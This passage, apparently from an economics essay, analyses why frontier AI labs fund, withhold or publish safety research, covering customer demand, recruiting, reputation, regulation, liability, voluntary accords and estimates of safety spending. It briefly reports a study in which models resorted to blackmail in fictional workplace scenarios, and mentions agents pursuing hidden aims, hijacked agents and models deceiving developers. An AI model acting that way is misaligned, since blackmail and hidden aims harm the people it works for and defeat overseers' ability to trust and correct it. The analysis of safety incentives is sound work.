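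Where Anthropic does lead, its coding tools may explain much of its success. Menlo estimated that Anthropic received 54% of spending on coding, compared with 21% for OpenAI. Assuming Menlo's figures for coding and for all spending are comparable, Anthropic trailed OpenAI outside coding if coding made up more than about 39% of the total. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) found that engineering teams accounted for 72% of the AI spending that Ramp could classify. That figure comes from a later year and a different group of companies, but it suggests that coding is a large part of the market.

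Performance and price may not fully explain which AI developer customers choose. Ramp's *How did Anthropic do it?* reports that by February 2026 Anthropic was winning about 70% of first-time buyers who chose between it and OpenAI, even though OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, was roughly as good and cheaper. Ara Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist, suggested that Claude might have become fashionable. In *A few underrated trends in AI and software adoption*, he later gave most of the credit to Anthropic's coding model and its easy-to-use agents, though he thought a public dispute with the US government had also helped.

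Anthropic's conduct, like its warning to investors about added safety testing, suggests that some safety measures lose it business. Forrester's *Anthropic Doubles Down On Agentic For The Enterprise* reports that Anthropic relaxed some of its more cautious safeguards to stay competitive. Bengio and colleagues similarly warn that heavy spending on reducing risk may put a company at a disadvantage. Customers who want a model that protects their data can still object to one that takes longer to arrive or refuses too many requests.

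### Customers' response to the Pentagon dispute

In February 2026, Anthropic refused to drop its safeguards against the use of Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon blacklisted the company, which lost its contract, and OpenAI made a deal to replace it. A day later, Claude became the most downloaded app in the United States, according to Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026). IBTimes UK's *OpenAI's Department of Defense Partnership Backfires* cites data from the research company Sensor Tower showing US uninstalls of ChatGPT rising 295% in a day and downloads falling 13%.

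Anthropic said more than a million people a day signed up for Claude the following week, according to Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). But it lost large partnerships with defence contractors. Many of the new users may never have paid for the app, so the sign-ups don't show whether Anthropic gained or lost money overall.

The dispute was only part of the reason for the surge. Claude had already entered the App Store's top ten on 13 February, after Anthropic advertised during the Super Bowl, according to 9to5Mac. The dispute also can't explain Anthropic's lead among first-time business buyers, because Ramp's February figures mostly cover the weeks before it.

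Even so, the dispute is good evidence that some consumers will switch products over a company's principles. Anyone could understand Anthropic's position from a news headline. A method for detecting hidden aims would be much harder for the public to judge, so a lab that paid for one could not expect a similar response.

### Why labs may hide safety methods that sell

If a safety method wins customers, a lab can profit from being the only one to have it. The lab then has reason to keep the method secret unless publishing would bring larger gains, for example by attracting researchers. Labs therefore have the most reason to hide the safety work that customers are most willing to pay for.

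OpenAI's treatment of its training methods fits this pattern. It published its work on human feedback in early 2022, before ChatGPT showed how valuable the method could be. Its March 2023 report on GPT-4 gave no details of how OpenAI had trained the model, citing competition and safety as reasons.

A lab that keeps its method secret may still want to publish a test. To persuade a bank that its agents resist hijacking, Lab A needs a test that the bank trusts. Rivals could use the published test to find weaknesses in their own agents, though they would still have to work out how to fix them. But Lab A has reason to publish only the tests on which its models do well.

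Research on preventing loss of control wins few customers, so labs have less commercial reason to keep it secret but also less reason to fund it. Some methods help prevent loss of control and also protect customers. A monitor that stops a hijacked agent from emptying a customer's bank account might also stop an agent that is pursuing hidden aims. Customers would pay for the protection against hijacking, and the public would get the protection against hidden aims at no extra cost. But the lab would then have a commercial reason to keep the monitor from its rivals, even though their agents could be just as dangerous.

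## What publishing earns in reputation and recruits

A lab can also profit from safety research that no customer pays for if publishing it helps the lab hire researchers or makes outsiders trust the lab more. Unlike the profit from keeping a method exclusive, these benefits depend on publishing.

### Why companies publish

Rosenberg (1990), in *Why do firms do basic research (with their own money)?*, asked why companies pay for research that their competitors can use. Part of his answer was that doing basic research gives a company access to a network of scientists. The company then hears about new findings early and has the absorptive capacity to tell which ones matter.

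*Published Papers, Tacit Competencies and Corporate Management* (Hicks, 1995) explains why companies publish their results. A paper signals that a company has the tacit knowledge behind the result. It also builds the technical reputation a company needs to trade knowledge with others, which scientists mostly do by barter. Suppose Lab A publishes a paper on auditing models. A researcher at Lab B may ask Lab A why her own version keeps failing, and offer a useful tip in return. Neither lab has to price what it learns, which avoids some of the difficulty of selling know-how.

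### What scientists give up in order to publish

In 2004 the economist Scott Stern tested whether scientists accept lower pay for the freedom to publish. He collected the competing job offers that individual biologists received as they finished their postdoctoral work. Comparing average pay at companies that do and don't allow publishing would have been misleading, because those that do may also hire better scientists.

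In an invented example, a sought-after biologist has offers of $120,000 from a company that lets her publish and $140,000 from one that doesn't, so she would have to give up $20,000 to publish. A less able biologist has a single offer of $80,000, without publishing. Publishing still seems to go with higher pay across the three offers, because the one that allows it is $120,000 and the two that don't average $110,000.

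Stern found the same pattern when he compared job offers made to the same person. Offers that allowed publishing paid roughly a fifth to a quarter less. The result held when he excluded university jobs, but it depended on comparing each person's offers with one another.

Later surveys suggest that researchers vary widely around this average. For *Not all scientists pay to be scientists* (2014), Sauermann and Roach asked more than 1,900 science and engineering PhD candidates how much extra pay they would want for a job that barred them from publishing. Some would not take such a job at almost any price, but over a third of those most likely to go into industrial research would give up publishing for no extra pay. A lab could therefore keep its results secret cheaply by hiring people who don't mind. The drawback is that abler researchers tend to care more about publishing, which Sauermann and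 Roach also found among 1,400 junior life scientists in *The Price of Silence*.

AI researchers earn far more than Stern's biologists. In *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026) linked the publications of 42,000 AI researchers to US employment records. In 2021 the top 1% earned about $1.94 million in industry and $392,000 in universities, in 2015 dollars. Researchers who moved permanently from a university to industry then published 65% fewer papers a year, while their earnings rose 63% compared with those of similar researchers who changed jobs within academia. Many have evidently accepted publishing less while earning more, though some may have moved for the computing power.

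If a lab pays a researcher $1 million a year and a rival offers $2 million, the freedom to publish would have to be worth $1 million a year to her to make her stay. A researcher who is already rich may care less about another million than about what she works on. Safety researchers may also be willing to give up more pay to publish than other AI researchers are. In the 2014 survey, people who wanted to contribute to society would give up more, and someone who fears an accident at any lab has a reason to want every lab to read her work. But this is an inference from other fields, so a lab can't assume that it could hire safety researchers at Stern's discount.

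### Recruiting and keeping researchers

Competition for staff seems to make companies publish. In *Scientists and Firm-level Appropriation Strategy in Artificial Intelligence Research*, Ahmed combined 200 million job advertisements with 1.1 million publications from the US AI industry. He found that recruiting leads companies to publish more papers, mainly in the fields where they are hiring.

It is harder to show that publishing attracts or keeps staff. The table combines retention figures from the venture capital firm SignalFire (2025) with hiring figures from the data company Zeki, reported in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026).

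| Lab | Staff who stayed at least two years | Researchers and engineers hired for each one who left | Yearly growth in researchers and engineers since 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 22 (2025) | 152% |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | About 2 (third quarter of 2026) | 27% |
| OpenAI | 67% | 5.7 (2025) | 97% |

DeepMind hired about 12 people for every one who left in the second quarter of 2023. Zeki's founder points out that the decline coincided with DeepMind's tighter publication rules. But five current and former employees gave Nolan other reasons, including cash offers from Meta and Microsoft, low morale, and the chance to own shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before they go public. A former engineer said that people who had joined a research lab suddenly found themselves building products for Google.

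Hires per departure also depend heavily on how fast a lab grows. If 10% of a lab's staff leave each year, the lab makes about 3.7 hires per departure when it grows by 27% a year, and about 16 when it grows by 152%. Much of Anthropic's lead on this measure could therefore come from its expansion.

The retention figures don't have this problem, but they come from LinkedIn profiles and include all staff, not just safety researchers. They also cover people hired between 2021 and early 2023, according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*, so their first two years had ended before news of DeepMind's new rules came out.

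Departures are better evidence of how much researchers value publishing when the reason for leaving is stated. Tom Cunningham, an economics researcher, left OpenAI in September 2025 after growing frustrated with limits on publishing, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*, which relies on reporting by WIRED. At least one colleague on his team also left. According to Gizmodo, OpenAI had reportedly become more guarded about negative findings, such as estimates of the jobs AI might replace. Cunningham's team studied the economy rather than safety, but safety researchers also produce findings that their employer may not like.

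A lab can also lose staff by publishing, because a good paper brings its author to rivals' attention. Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026), in *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, compared people whose papers a leading AI conference accepted with similar people whose papers it rejected. Acceptance raised the chance of moving to a top technology firm within one to three years by 2 to 6 percentage points. Wu (2024) found that computer scientists in industry with a new paper changed companies more often than coworkers without one.

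The saving on pay may therefore be temporary. Sauermann and Roach point out that a scientist who accepts less pay because papers will help her career may later leave or want a raise. A lab is more likely to keep the saving if its researchers publish because they want others to use their work.

### Credibility with officials and journalists

Most officials and journalists can't repeat a lab's experiments, so they judge it partly by what it discloses, as British lawmakers did when DeepMind's safety report was late.

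Publishing bad news can also make a lab look candid. In June 2025 Anthropic published a study in which models from several developers, including its own, resorted to blackmail in fictional workplace scenarios. Readers of the press coverage learned that Anthropic's models had misbehaved, but also that its competitors' models had, and that Anthropic had run the tests.

A reputation of this kind doesn't guarantee favorable coverage. In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research team, resigned with a warning that the world was in peril. Global News' *Anthropic AI safety researcher quits, says the ‘world is in peril’* mentions Anthropic's reports on the safety of its products, but also the $1.5 billion the company agreed to pay authors over pirated books.

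Credibility also depends on publishing unfavorable results. Suppose Lab A runs ten studies, gets six reassuring results and four worrying ones, and publishes only the six. Outsiders see a perfect record until they learn about the other four, and then they have reason to doubt all of it. When Cunningham left, he complained that his team was becoming a "de facto advocacy arm" for OpenAI. If officials believe this about a lab's research, its papers will do little to persuade them.

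### Free help from outside researchers

In 2024, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a large set of sparse autoencoders for its open Gemma 2 models. A sparse autoencoder breaks down a model's internal activity into parts that people may be able to interpret. Training hundreds of them takes more computing power than most universities can spare, but anyone can use the ones DeepMind released.

In January 2025 a group of mostly Stanford researchers used sparse autoencoders published by DeepMind in AxBench, a benchmark of ways to control a model's behaviour. They found that giving the model instructions worked better than steering it with the autoencoders. Two months later, DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it would give sparse autoencoders lower priority, after disappointing results of its own. By publishing them, DeepMind got an independent check on a research programme without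 paying for it.

In a hypothetical case, 20 outsiders each spend half a year working with Lab A's tools. If similar researchers would cost the lab $1 million a year each, their work is worth $10 million. Even if Lab A can use only a tenth of it, the lab gains $1 million, which may be enough to pay for releasing and maintaining the code. Rivals can use the same work, so the gain does not give Lab A an advantage over them.

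A lab's publications can also influence what other people study. Interest in sparse autoencoders grew quickly after Anthropic published a paper on them in 2023, and free tools then made them an easy choice for students with small budgets. Students who hope to work at a frontier lab also have reason to pick topics that labs care about. The lab gains recruits who already know its methods.

University researchers still write most AI papers. Akcigit and colleagues found that 68% of US AI researchers worked in industry by 2019, but industry's share of papers was about 32%. A lab that influences academics' choice of topics can therefore affect much more research than it publishes. The public benefits if the lab has chosen well, but otherwise many groups may pursue the same disappointing technique or neglect problems that no lab wants to draw attention to.

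### Can these rewards cover the cost of publishing?

Suppose Lab A has 50 safety researchers who cost an average of $1 million a year. That average is plausible for a frontier lab, since Fortune (2026) describes reports of cash packages in the high six and seven figures. If writing papers takes 5% of their time, it costs $2.5 million a year. Preparing code for release and attending conferences adds $0.5 million, for a total of $3 million.

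If the freedom to publish lets Lab A pay 3% less, it saves $1.5 million. It can cover the other $1.5 million by keeping people longer. SignalFire's figures imply that about 18% of OpenAI's staff left each year, compared with about 11% of Anthropic's. A team of 50 would lose about nine people a year at OpenAI's rate and five at Anthropic's. If replacing a researcher costs a year's pay, publishing has to prevent only 1.5 departures a year, or 40% of the difference between the two labs.

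These savings would fall far short of the team's cost, which is $50 million a year excluding computing power. They give a lab a good reason to publish research it has already done, but a much weaker reason to do it.

The gains in reputation and recruiting may also fail to get the most valuable findings published. In the running example, Lab A gains $10 million more from keeping its method secret than from publishing it when the exclusivity profit is $30 million. Saving 20% on the whole team's pay would also be worth $10 million. But researchers choose a lab for its general policy on publishing, so Lab A could publish 19 papers out of 20, hold back the one that competitors most want, and keep most of the saving on pay.

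### Work that earns little recognition

Some useful safety work does little for a lab's reputation. Suppose a researcher has six months. She could invent a new test for hidden aims and show that it works on a small model, or check whether three existing tests still work on her lab's latest model. The checks might be more useful to every lab, but a conference is more likely to accept a paper on the new test, and a newspaper is more likely to write about it.

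Negative results have a similar problem. DeepMind's team published its disappointing results on sparse autoencoders in a blog post rather than a conference paper. Engineering work may produce no paper at all. Extending a monitoring system to cover every AI agent inside a company may do more to prevent an accident than inventing a clever new monitor, but few outsiders will know about it.

Recruiting can also lead a lab to publish on the wrong subjects. Ahmed found that companies publish more in the fields where they are hiring. If a lab mainly wants to hire people who can make its models more capable, recruiting gives it little reason to publish on safety.

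A lab can gain a reputation for safety by appearing safe, whether or not it is. A striking paper about how a future model might deceive its developers can impress recruits and officials while the lab neglects the security of its current test environments. Outsiders can read the paper, but they may not learn of the neglect until something goes wrong.

### Do convictions explain more than rewards?

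Labs may fund and publish safety research mainly because their founders and staff think it matters. The former OpenAI employees who founded Anthropic in 2021 promised a more safety-centred approach before the company had any customers. According to OODA Loop, Dario Amodei said in 2025 that Anthropic would not match Meta's highest pay offers and that employees were staying anyway.

Some researchers have also given up well-paid jobs over their convictions. When Sharma quit Anthropic, he wrote that his team constantly faced pressure to set aside what matters most (Semafor, *Anthropic safety researcher quits, warning ‘world is in peril’*, 2026). Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI the same week over its plans for advertising, saying the company seemed to have stopped asking the questions she had joined to help answer. *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks,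 2026) reports that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 because he feared that AI could cause human extinction.

Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that important staff who remained at Anthropic publicly endorsed the view that AI companies may be racing towards catastrophe. Their endorsement was probably not a recruiting strategy, although it might appeal to people who share the worry.

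These cases are good evidence that convictions affect where people work, but weaker evidence about why labs spend money on safety, because a profit-seeking owner would also respond to employees' convictions. If 50 researchers would each accept $100,000 less a year to work at a lab that takes safety seriously, an owner who cares only about profit can spend up to $5 million a year on satisfying them without losing money. A founder who cares about safety, by contrast, would pay for some research even if it saved the lab nothing.

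Spending on safety research that brings a lab no recognition would suggest that its leaders believe in the work. A lab that mainly wants a good reputation would probably cut replications, internal engineering and unpublished research first when money is short. Leaders who believe in the work would probably protect whatever they think reduces the danger most, and publish findings even when they embarrass the lab.

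AI systems that do research may provide another test of why labs publish. If these systems reduce the number of people a lab needs to hire, a lab that publishes to attract recruits should publish less, while one that publishes out of conviction should publish at least as much, since each finding would cost less. Anthropic's planned sale of shares to the public could also be a test, because new shareholders may object to spending that its founders were willing to approve.

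An economist could test what attracts safety researchers to a lab by repeating Stern's study with those who have offers from several labs. If they accept lower pay only from labs that let them publish, they value openness itself. If they accept lower pay just as readily for safety work that will stay secret, a lab can hire them without sharing anything with its rivals.

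## What publishing earns from regulators and courts

Publishing safety research can also help a lab with regulators and courts. Regulators want reports on the safety of the lab's models, and research gives it something to report. Published research may also help the lab convince a court that it took reasonable care. The lab can also use its research to persuade officials that strict new rules are unnecessary, or to push for rules that would cost its rivals more than itself.

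### What labs must disclose

The EU's AI Act has covered general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to fine their developers a year later. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The US federal government has mostly favoured voluntary safeguards, as Tam explains in *United States*, but several states have passed their own laws.

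| Law | Status in December 2026 | Main duties of the largest developers | Does it reward new safety research? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | Test models, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents | Indirectly, because tests must reflect the state of the art |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model, report critical incidents | No |
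| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report incidents | No |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Audits start in 2028 | Undergo a yearly independent audit of compliance | Indirectly, if auditors need better methods |

The state laws mainly reward reporting. A lab with no good way of detecting hidden aims can comply with SB 53 by accurately describing what it does instead. The law also lets labs withhold trade secrets, so a lab with a good detection method doesn't have to reveal how it works.

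Suppose the method in the running example would save Lab A $2 million in preparing these reports. Lab A would then pay up to $52 million for the research instead of $50 million. But it would save the same $2 million if it reported the results and kept the method secret, so the law gives it no extra reason to share.

SB 53 can discourage ambitious promises. California can fine large developers up to $1 million for each violation, including failing to follow their own published frameworks. If Lab A promises in its framework to run its new method on every model and then skips one, it breaks the law, but a lab that never made the promise can skip the method without breaking it.

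The EU's rules do more to spread good methods. If Lab A publishes a better test, other labs may have to run it because their own tests no longer reflect the state of the art. The EU's voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, also says that cheaper methods that work equally well deserve recognition. This gives a lab some reason to look for a cheaper test. But a better test could cost more than the old one, and Lab A would have to run it too.

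### Reasonable care and the *T.J. Hooper* case

Under a negligence rule, published research can help a lab show it took reasonable care, especially if other experts have checked the method and the lab can prove it used that method. But the research can also raise the standard the lab has to meet.

The best-known case on this point is *The T.J. Hooper*, which a US appeals court decided in 1932. Two tugs were towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast in March 1928 when a gale sank two of the barges. The tugs had no working radios, so their captains missed forecasts that had led other tugs to take shelter. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court held the tugs' owner liable. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a useful, affordable device.

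A published safety method could play the same role as the radio. Before Lab A publishes, a court can hardly blame Lab C for not using a method it had never heard of. Afterwards, someone harmed by Lab C's model can argue that Lab C should have used the method, even if no other lab did.

This can benefit Lab A. In the earlier illustration, running the test costs each lab $18 million, and Labs C and D don't run it because they would gain only $15 million each. Suppose that once the method is public, each of them expects to pay $4 million more in damages if it skips the test. Running it is now worth $19 million to each, so both do. Lab A gets the test's protection against accidents at Labs C and D without paying them to run it.

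But publishing also gives Lab A's victims a better case against it. Suppose the lab runs the method on major releases but not on weekly updates, and an update causes harm. The victims can use Lab A's paper to show that the lab knew about the danger and how to detect it. US courts generally accept a company's internal safety rules as evidence of what reasonable care requires, though not as proof.

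The extra liability can prevent research altogether. In the running example, the research costs $40 million, and Lab A gains $30 million from using the method in its own models and $20 million from its rivals using it. If the exclusivity profit is $5 million and publishing adds L million dollars to Lab A's expected liability, the lab's choices are as follows.

| Added liability from publishing (L) | If Lab A already has the method | If Lab A has not started the research |
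|---|---|---|
| Less than 10 | Publishes | Does the research and publishes |
| 10 to 15 | Publishes | Does no research |
| More than 15 | Keeps it secret | Does no research |

Secrecy protects a lab only partly, because victims who sue can usually demand internal documents. A jury may judge a lab more harshly for hiding a known danger than for publishing a finding and applying it imperfectly. A lab that worries only about lawsuits may therefore be safest if it avoids looking for certain problems. *The T.J. Hooper* limits this tactic only when a precaution is already available.

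Publication also affects liability under European law. The EU's new product liability rules apply to products, including software, that go on sale after 9 December 2026, and victims need not prove negligence. But in most member states a company can escape liability if scientific and technical knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect. The EU's highest court held in 1997, under the older rules, that such knowledge counts only if it was accessible. By publishing a way to detect hidden aims, Lab A could therefore take this defence away from every lab, including itself.

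Lawmakers could give developers more reason to be careful. An early version of SB 813, a California bill introduced in 2025, would have given developers a defence in some lawsuits if an approved private body had certified their models. Outside audits could have a similar effect without a new law. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* argues that audits would help courts distinguish negligence from an accident or a gap in best practice. Either approach would reward labs for using accepted methods, whether or not they developed those methods themselves.

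### Heading off stricter rules

Companies sometimes restrain themselves to avoid regulation. In a 2000 model by the economists John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett, companies first decide how much pollution to cut voluntarily. Consumers then decide whether to pay the cost of organising a campaign for a law. If the companies have already cut enough, the campaign is no longer worth its cost.

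Suppose a strict AI law would bring campaigners $80 million in benefits, and winning it would cost them $30 million. They would be $50 million better off, so labs can prevent the campaign and avoid the law by voluntarily providing safety that the campaigners value at slightly more than $50 million. If the campaign would cost $70 million, the labs need to provide only slightly more than $10 million worth of safety.

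Maxwell and his co-authors tested the idea on toxic emissions in US states. They used membership of conservation groups as a measure of the threat of regulation, and found that companies cut emissions more in states where membership was higher. People in those states may also have put pressure on companies in other ways, for example as customers or neighbours.

Avoiding regulation is itself a shared good, because a lab that did nothing to prevent a law also escapes it. Suppose Lab A's research lowers the chance of a law by 10 percentage points, and the law would cost the four labs $200 million, half of it falling on Lab A. The research saves the labs $20 million on average, but Lab A gets only $10 million. A public promise may also prevent a law more cheaply than research does.

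### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads or other executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company agreed to monitor its models, have an internal team check the controls, bring in an outside auditor, and put an independent board committee in charge of oversight. Basu (2026) summed up the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

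The Accord has no legal force and sets no penalties. The National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that companies can choose and pay their own auditors and need not publish the results. The Accord doesn't call for new research, but it commits the companies to meet and "establish standards and best practices", according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), which could help known methods spread. Gan accepts that the audits could lower the risk of catastrophe by increasing safety effort.

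The government has since begun to put the Accord into practice. Its AI task force adopted a charter in October (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). On 3 December the task force met the companies, and the White House announced dates for their commitments, which remain voluntary (CNA, 2026, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*). The companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. They also committed to minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, and will aim to have their board committees meet by then.

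The Cato Institute notes that because the companies made their commitments in public, the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, might be able to punish those that break them. This would give labs a reason to keep their promises, but also to promise only what they were sure they could do.

### The planned standards body

OpenAI said on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). The planned name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Stan (2026) reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the body would be modelled on FINRA, the private organisation that oversees US brokers. FINRA can fine or expel its members, and US law requires most brokers to belong to it. A voluntary AI body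 would have much less power.

According to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026), the three companies hoped in late September to launch the group by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight. It does not appear to have launched by early December.

*谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026) reports that the planned body would support outside testing of models before release, set rules for reporting accidents, and certify auditors. Its planners had not decided whether it should run tests itself, which could duplicate the work of a US government centre. Common tests would be useful shared research, and members could divide the cost. A body that only certified auditors would create demand for such tests but might not pay anyone to develop them.

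The theory of heading off regulation doesn't fit the three labs very well. According to 李, they wanted to set up a framework with the government, and the White House had drafted an order for a public-private regulator. The plan stalled after Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly opposed it, and the White House told the labs to agree on standards among themselves first. OpenAI also backs a federal proposal on AI governance, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It’s Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026).

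But a lab risks little by backing a law that is unlikely to pass. The same article described the chances of any proposal passing in 2026 as slim, and reported that Trump had called fears of AI destroying humanity a hoax. In the model by Maxwell and his co-authors, a weak threat of regulation gives companies little reason to do more voluntarily. The state laws may therefore give labs a stronger reason to act than anything under discussion in Washington.

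### Rules that cost rivals more

A company can also gain from regulation. Steven Salop and David Scheffman explained in 1983 that a company may profit from a measure that raises its own costs if the measure raises its rivals' costs more. The company doesn't have to accept losses now in the hope of higher profits later, as it would if it cut prices to drive rivals out of business.

Suppose a safety rule costs Lab A 1 cent per query and its smaller rivals 4 cents. If the rivals charge more and the market price rises by 3 cents, Lab A earns 2 cents more on each query it sells, so it gains overall unless it loses too many sales. Fixed costs also weigh less on larger companies. A yearly audit that costs $10 million takes 1% of revenue at a company with $1 billion in revenue, but 0.01% at one with $100 billion.

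This tactic gives a lab reason to publish the evidence from its research but not the software. Lab A needs the evidence to convince officials that hidden aims are dangerous and that a lab can detect them. But if it also gives away software that cuts its rivals' costs to 1 cent, the price may rise by only 1 cent, and Lab A would gain nothing.

Critics accuse the labs of using safety this way. *Incumbent Advantage*, a blog post from AI Central, argues that if the Accord becomes law, its signatories will already meet the rules they wrote, while open-model developers and smaller companies will have to pay for new teams and audits. It adds that the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has called the labs' safety campaign a strategy to keep competitors out. Smaller labs have also complained about being left out of decisions, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private.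 Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* in August, when the largest AI companies met officials at the White House. According to 李, some in the industry also worry that the standards body could make it hard for open-model developers to take part in setting standards.

The labs reject the accusation. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, compared their cooperation to the airline industry's and said there were many precedents for companies helping each other on safety. Dario Amodei answered similar criticism of Anthropic in October 2025. He said the company had supported SB 53's exemption for businesses with revenue below $500 million, and that harming startups made no sense for Anthropic because so many were its customers.

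Amodei's reply is persuasive about small startups, because a company trying to raise their costs would not want to exempt them. It is less persuasive about large rivals. A company that earns $600 million a year would face the same duties as one that earns a hundred times as much, and it is more likely than a small startup to compete with Anthropic.

The Accord is weak evidence for the critics' view, because it puts no duties on anyone who didn't sign it. Meta and Nvidia, which had opposed a regulator, also signed it, and it is hard to see why they would help Anthropic and OpenAI shut out competitors. A law with expensive tests and no exemptions would be stronger evidence, especially if the labs that lobbied for it refused to share the tools needed to comply. But a rule that raises rivals' costs can still be worth having. If it prevents $900 million of harm to outsiders, a few million dollars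 of extra profit for Lab A is a poor reason to reject it.

### What happened in the chemical industry

Voluntary schemes may attract companies that want to look responsible without changing much. Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested this in a 2000 study of Responsible Care, a programme that the main US chemical trade association launched in the late 1980s. A leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people in 1984 and damaged the whole industry's reputation. The association required its members to follow codes of practice on matters such as pollution and accidents, but in those years it did not penalise members that fell short.

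King and Lenox compared the programme's members with other chemical companies over about a decade. They used the emissions that factories must report to the US government, weighted by each chemical's toxicity and adjusted for the factory's size and line of business. Companies that polluted more than similar companies were more likely to take part. Members improved no faster than non-members, and may have improved more slowly.

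A later study, published in 2013 by Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger, estimated that membership in Responsible Care raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% compared with similar plants outside the programme. The results show that a respected programme can leave its members' behaviour no better than that of outsiders. They don't prove that polluters joined to avoid scrutiny, because companies had other reasons to belong to the trade association.

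The finding about who joins applies less to the Accord, because all the leading US labs signed it. The lack of improvement is more relevant, because the Accord, like Responsible Care in its early years, has no penalties. AI Central also argues that every signatory already had the controls the Accord describes. If so, a company could meet the December and January deadlines without making its models any safer.

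Labs have been more selective about another voluntary scheme, the Paris call for AI safety and security. It commits companies to allow some independent testing and to give early warnings of danger, and Anthropic and OpenAI have signed it but Google and Meta have not, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. It is hard to check whether the signatories were less careful to begin with, as King and Lenox could for chemical companies, because AI labs don't have to report anything as easy to compare as a factory's toxic emissions. Auditors could supply such a measure by running the same tests at every lab and publishing the results.

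## What labs in fact spend and publish

No frontier lab is known to publish a yearly budget for safety research. Any test of the theory therefore has to rely on partial evidence, such as one lab's computing use in a single week, counts of papers, grades from outside experts and accounts by former employees.

### What each measure misses

Spending seems the best measure of a lab's safety work because it covers both salaries and computing power, but the total depends on what the lab counts as safety. A hypothetical lab with a $1 billion research and development budget spends $20 million researching ways to detect hidden aims in AI models, $30 million using known methods to make its chatbot more reliable, and $50 million running monitors on its own AI agents. Its safety spending is 10% of the budget if all three count, but only 2% if safety research alone counts.

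Computing power is easy to measure, but a study in which a few experts read transcripts uses little of it. Gan (2026) points out in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* that it is also harder to tell safety research from capability research than to see how many chips a project uses. A team's share of computing power can also mislead, because labs are expanding so fast. In Gan's scenario, computing power doubles every six months, so a team with a constant 5% has twice as much after half a year. Gan assumes the 5% figure rather than measuring it.

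Headcounts of safety researchers depend on job titles. An engineer who builds secure test environments may do more for safety than someone on the alignment team, but would probably not be counted. Counts of papers omit any work a lab doesn't publish.

Researchers also disagree about which harms belong under safety. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a study of 69,290 papers accepted at ten major venues from 2020 to 2025, counts safety and ethics research separately and checks whether the abstracts mention harm to people or name Black communities. A paper about a hiring tool that rejects Black applicants could count as safety research, ethics research or both. Including biased AI among the examples in the survey of machine learning experts cited by Trout left the share who wanted more safety research about the same, but reduced the share who chose "much more".

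### Anthropic's figures for one week

Anthropic has published the most direct figure on safety work of any frontier lab. In its September 2026 post, *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, it proposed that labs report how they divide their computing power. About 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI R&D went to safety work, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. The share was about 12% for R&D driven by AI systems. The figures cover 13 to 20 July 2026, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*.

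Anthropic calls these estimates conservative and notes that some safety research needs people more than computing power. But the figures may include work that isn't research. In *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, Ghaffary describes the computing power as going to "safety monitoring". Anthropic had about 30,000 AI agents working at once in August, and it checked all their actions before they took effect. If the 6% includes these checks, the share for safety research is below 6%.

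Anthropic did not disclose its spending on safety research in its draft prospectus, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*, but the computing portion can be roughly estimated. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* reports that the company spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. If between half and all of this went to AI R&D, and safety's share of R&D computing in July was typical, computing for safety work cost about $270 million to $540 million, or 1.6% to 3.3% of Anthropic's revenue in that half. This estimate excludes salaries.

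Even the low end of the estimate for Anthropic's safety spending is about 27 times the whole budget of the AI Safety Fund, which the labs finance together. Anthropic therefore appears to spend far more on safety work it controls than the labs spend jointly, although some of its work may reach rivals through papers and free software.

### How many safety papers labs publish

Safety papers made up 0.3% of those accepted at three leading machine learning conferences in 2019 and 8.3% in 2026, not counting one conference still to come that year. These shares come from an AI model that classified all 55,794 papers by title and abstract. It put 2,328 under safety, a category that excluded fairness and ordinary reliability.

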